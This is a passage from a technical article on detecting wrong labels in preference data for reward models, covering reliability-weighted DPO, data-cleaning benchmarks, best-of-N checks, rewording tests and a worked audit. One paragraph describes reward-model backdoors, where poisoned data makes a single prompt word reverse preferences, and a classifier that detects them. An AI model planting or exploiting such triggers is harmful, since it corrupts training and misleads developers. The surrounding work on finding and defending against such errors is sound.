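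Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, proved how far any such method can go with one label per pair. Suppose it is as likely as not that an error reversed the label. Even with perfect knowledge of the true margin d, the best guess is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

which is the share of people who honestly prefer the less popular response. At a more realistic flip rate of 10%, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a label for the less popular response is a flip.

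| Share of people who prefer the popular response | Chance that a label for the other one is a flip |
|---|---|
| 60% | 14% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% |

Flags are therefore trustworthy only on clear-cut pairs. On near-ties, most of the suspicious labels are honest minority votes.

Luo and colleagues' method trains a policy directly on preferences and gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. A pair with weight 1 counts fully, one with weight 1/2 has no effect, and one with weight 0 counts as if its label were reversed. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. Before setting the weights, the method divides the margins by a robust estimate of their typical spread, because margins grow during training and a fixed cutoff would flag more and more pairs.

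In a simulation with flips only on clear-cut pairs, the method flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. With a real language model and random flips, it flagged 30 to 31% of the flips and 11 to 13% of the correct labels. At those rates, about 14% of pairs would be flagged when 10% of the labels are wrong and 18% when 30% are, so the number of flags is a weak measure of the error rate. The weights still helped training, and policies trained with them on 10 to 30% flipped labels won 53 to 55% of comparisons with an ordinary policy trained on clean labels. Luo and colleagues warn that the method can fail when flips depend on features of the responses, because the initial fit may already point in the wrong direction.

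In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B on the cleaned data and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The next table gives the average scores for some of the methods.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote of six public reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
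| The same vote, reverse the labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o as the only judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Average margin of eight models trained on the dataset, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |

On every dataset, it helped to remove the pairs whose labels most of six outside models disputed. Reversing those labels hurt on three of the four datasets, which seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' success with reversal. One explanation is that many disputed pairs in HelpSteer2 had vague or empty prompts, where neither response is good and reversing the label doesn't improve it. Wang and colleagues also reversed only the weakest pairs. They measured the effect of reversal on its own by the reward model's accuracy, though they report that reward models trained with their methods also led to better policies.

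A model trained on the suspect data may have learned its errors, which gives outside models an advantage. But outside models can still share a bias with one another and with the reward model that graded the results. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without verified labels, their benchmark can't measure how many wrong labels a method finds or how many correct ones it removes.

### Checks on the policy's own responses

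A best-of-N curve tests the reward model on the kind of selection it will be used for. The developer samples perhaps 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts, uses the reward model to pick the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and has a trusted judge grade the picks. If the judged quality stalls or falls as N grows, the top of the reward model's ranking is unreliable. The model's own scores can't show this because they rise with N either way.

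Wu's version used a clean reward model as the judge and detected random label flips. Human judges would be more convincing but cost more. The cheapest design compares the suspect model's pick directly with the reference model's, skipping prompts where both choose the same response. About 780 comparisons are enough to detect a 55–45 preference with 80% probability. The test can also detect shared errors, as long as the judges don't have the same bias. It doesn't show what happens once reinforcement learning has moved the policy to new kinds of responses. EPIC has the same limit, since its result depends on which situations it compares.

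Computing reward variance on the policy's responses requires only the reward model's scores. After normalization, a sharp drop in variance between two versions of a reward model is a reason to expect slower training. Reward variance is unproven as a test for label corruption, because flipped labels could plausibly raise or lower it. Harm-aware accuracy requires trusted labels as well as the policy's responses, and no one has tested how it responds to flipped labels.

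Rewording a prompt shouldn't change which response is best. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has 1,097 test cases, each with four responses in different styles and a prompt written to suit each response. Every prompt comes in three wordings, and a reward model counts as consistent if it ranks the four responses identically under all three. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy, 70.0%, but it picked the right response out of four 49.2% of the time and was consistent in 58.0% of cases.

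Consistency alone is weak evidence that a reward model is accurate. Two models trained with DPO had a pairwise accuracy of only about 55% but were consistent in 56 to 59% of cases. A reward model that scored responses only by length would be perfectly consistent when the prompt is reworded, because the responses stay the same. Rewording the responses is a better test for such shortcuts.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) has GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite the words that affect the scores most until the reward model reverses its preference. This search finds weaknesses but doesn't measure how often ordinary rewording, which doesn't target the weakest spot, would expose them. The paper also trains a small classifier on the reward model's internal features to recognize altered inputs, including those that trigger a backdoor, where poisoned training data makes a single word in the prompt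 reverse the model's preferences. The classifier learns from examples of altered inputs, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't train it the same way. Neither paper varied the share of wrong labels, so a link between ordinary label errors and sensitivity to rewording remains a guess.

### Which check finds which errors

The entries in the table apply when the developer has the trusted labels, models or judges that each check requires. Most entries for errors on hard pairs and for shared errors are inferences, because the published tests mainly used randomly flipped labels.

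| Check | Random errors | Errors on hard pairs | Shared errors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | Usually at 10% flips, reliably from 20% | Yes | Only with independent test labels | Tested on random flips |
| Two-sample test | From 10% flips | Yes | Only if the reference models lack them | Tested on random flips |
| Scale-free margin | About as well as accuracy | About as well as accuracy | Only with independent test labels | Proposed |
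| Relabeled hard pairs | Yes | Best suited | If the new annotators lack the bias | Proposed |
| Corruption ladder | Gives a rough rate | Overstates the rate | No | Proposed; flips themselves tested |
| Repeat labels | Gives a rate | Mixed with honest disagreement | Only with different annotators | Established; direction test proposed |
| Agreement between models | Yes | Yes | No | Proposed |
| Correlation with length | Yes, but not the rate | Unknown | If they follow length | Observed under random flips |
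| Flagged labels | About 30% of flips found | Poorly | Only with outside models | Tested on random flips |
| Best-of-N with a trusted judge | Yes | Yes | If the judge lacks the bias | Tested on random flips |
| Reward variance | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Proposed |
| Rewording | Unknown | Unknown | Some shortcuts | Proposed |

Resolution and log loss (computed after fitting a temperature) are worth using alongside McNemar's test, because they need the same trusted labels and respond to lost information that accuracy can miss.

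### A worked audit

The following example applies the calculations above to invented numbers. Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs from a team whose labels have been reliable, and 100,000 new pairs from another team. A reward model trained on the new pairs scores one point lower on its own held-out split than a model trained on the first team's pairs scores on its split.

The first step is to read the data. If a fault affects 3% of pairs, as the UltraFeedback bug roughly did, a random sample of 100 pairs has a 95% chance of containing at least one example, although the reader still has to recognize it. It is also worth reading another hundred pairs, chosen for the most extreme scores and the most negative margins. The developer can, on the same day, score one fixed set of responses with both reward models and compare how strongly each model's scores correlate with length. Here,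 the correlation has risen from 0.16 to 0.22.

The developer next has careful annotators blindly relabel 1,000 pairs from each team, mixed together. They disagree with 20% of the old team's labels and 27% of the new team's, a difference of nearly four standard errors. If the careful annotators and the old team make equally many mistakes, both have an error rate of 11%, and the new team's rate is about 20%. Where the annotators disagree with the original labels, the old team's labels favor the longer response about half the time, but the new team's do so in 170 of 270 cases, so the new team is biased toward longer responses.

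The third step is training. The developer keeps the 2,000 relabeled pairs out of the training data, collects two more fresh labels for each, and treats the majority of the three labels as correct. The developer then trains four reward models per team, with the same settings and amount of data, which allows a two-sample test that shuffles whole models. McNemar's test on the 2,000 pairs would almost always detect damage on the scale of Wu's 30% flips, but would detect the effect of 10% flips only about one time in five. The developer should also report accuracy separately for pairs where the shorter response is better, since the damage is expected there.

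If the reward models differ, about 800 human comparisons of their best-of-16 picks show whether the difference matters for the responses users would see. Reinforcement learning runs come last because they cost the most. They need repeating because nearly identical reward models can produce slightly different policies, as they did in Malik and colleagues' experiment.

In this case, the money is better spent on having the careful annotators relabel the new team's pairs whose responses differ most in length. The developer can skip the corruption ladder, which would misrepresent a bias toward length as a rate of random flips. Reversing every flagged label would also be a mistake.
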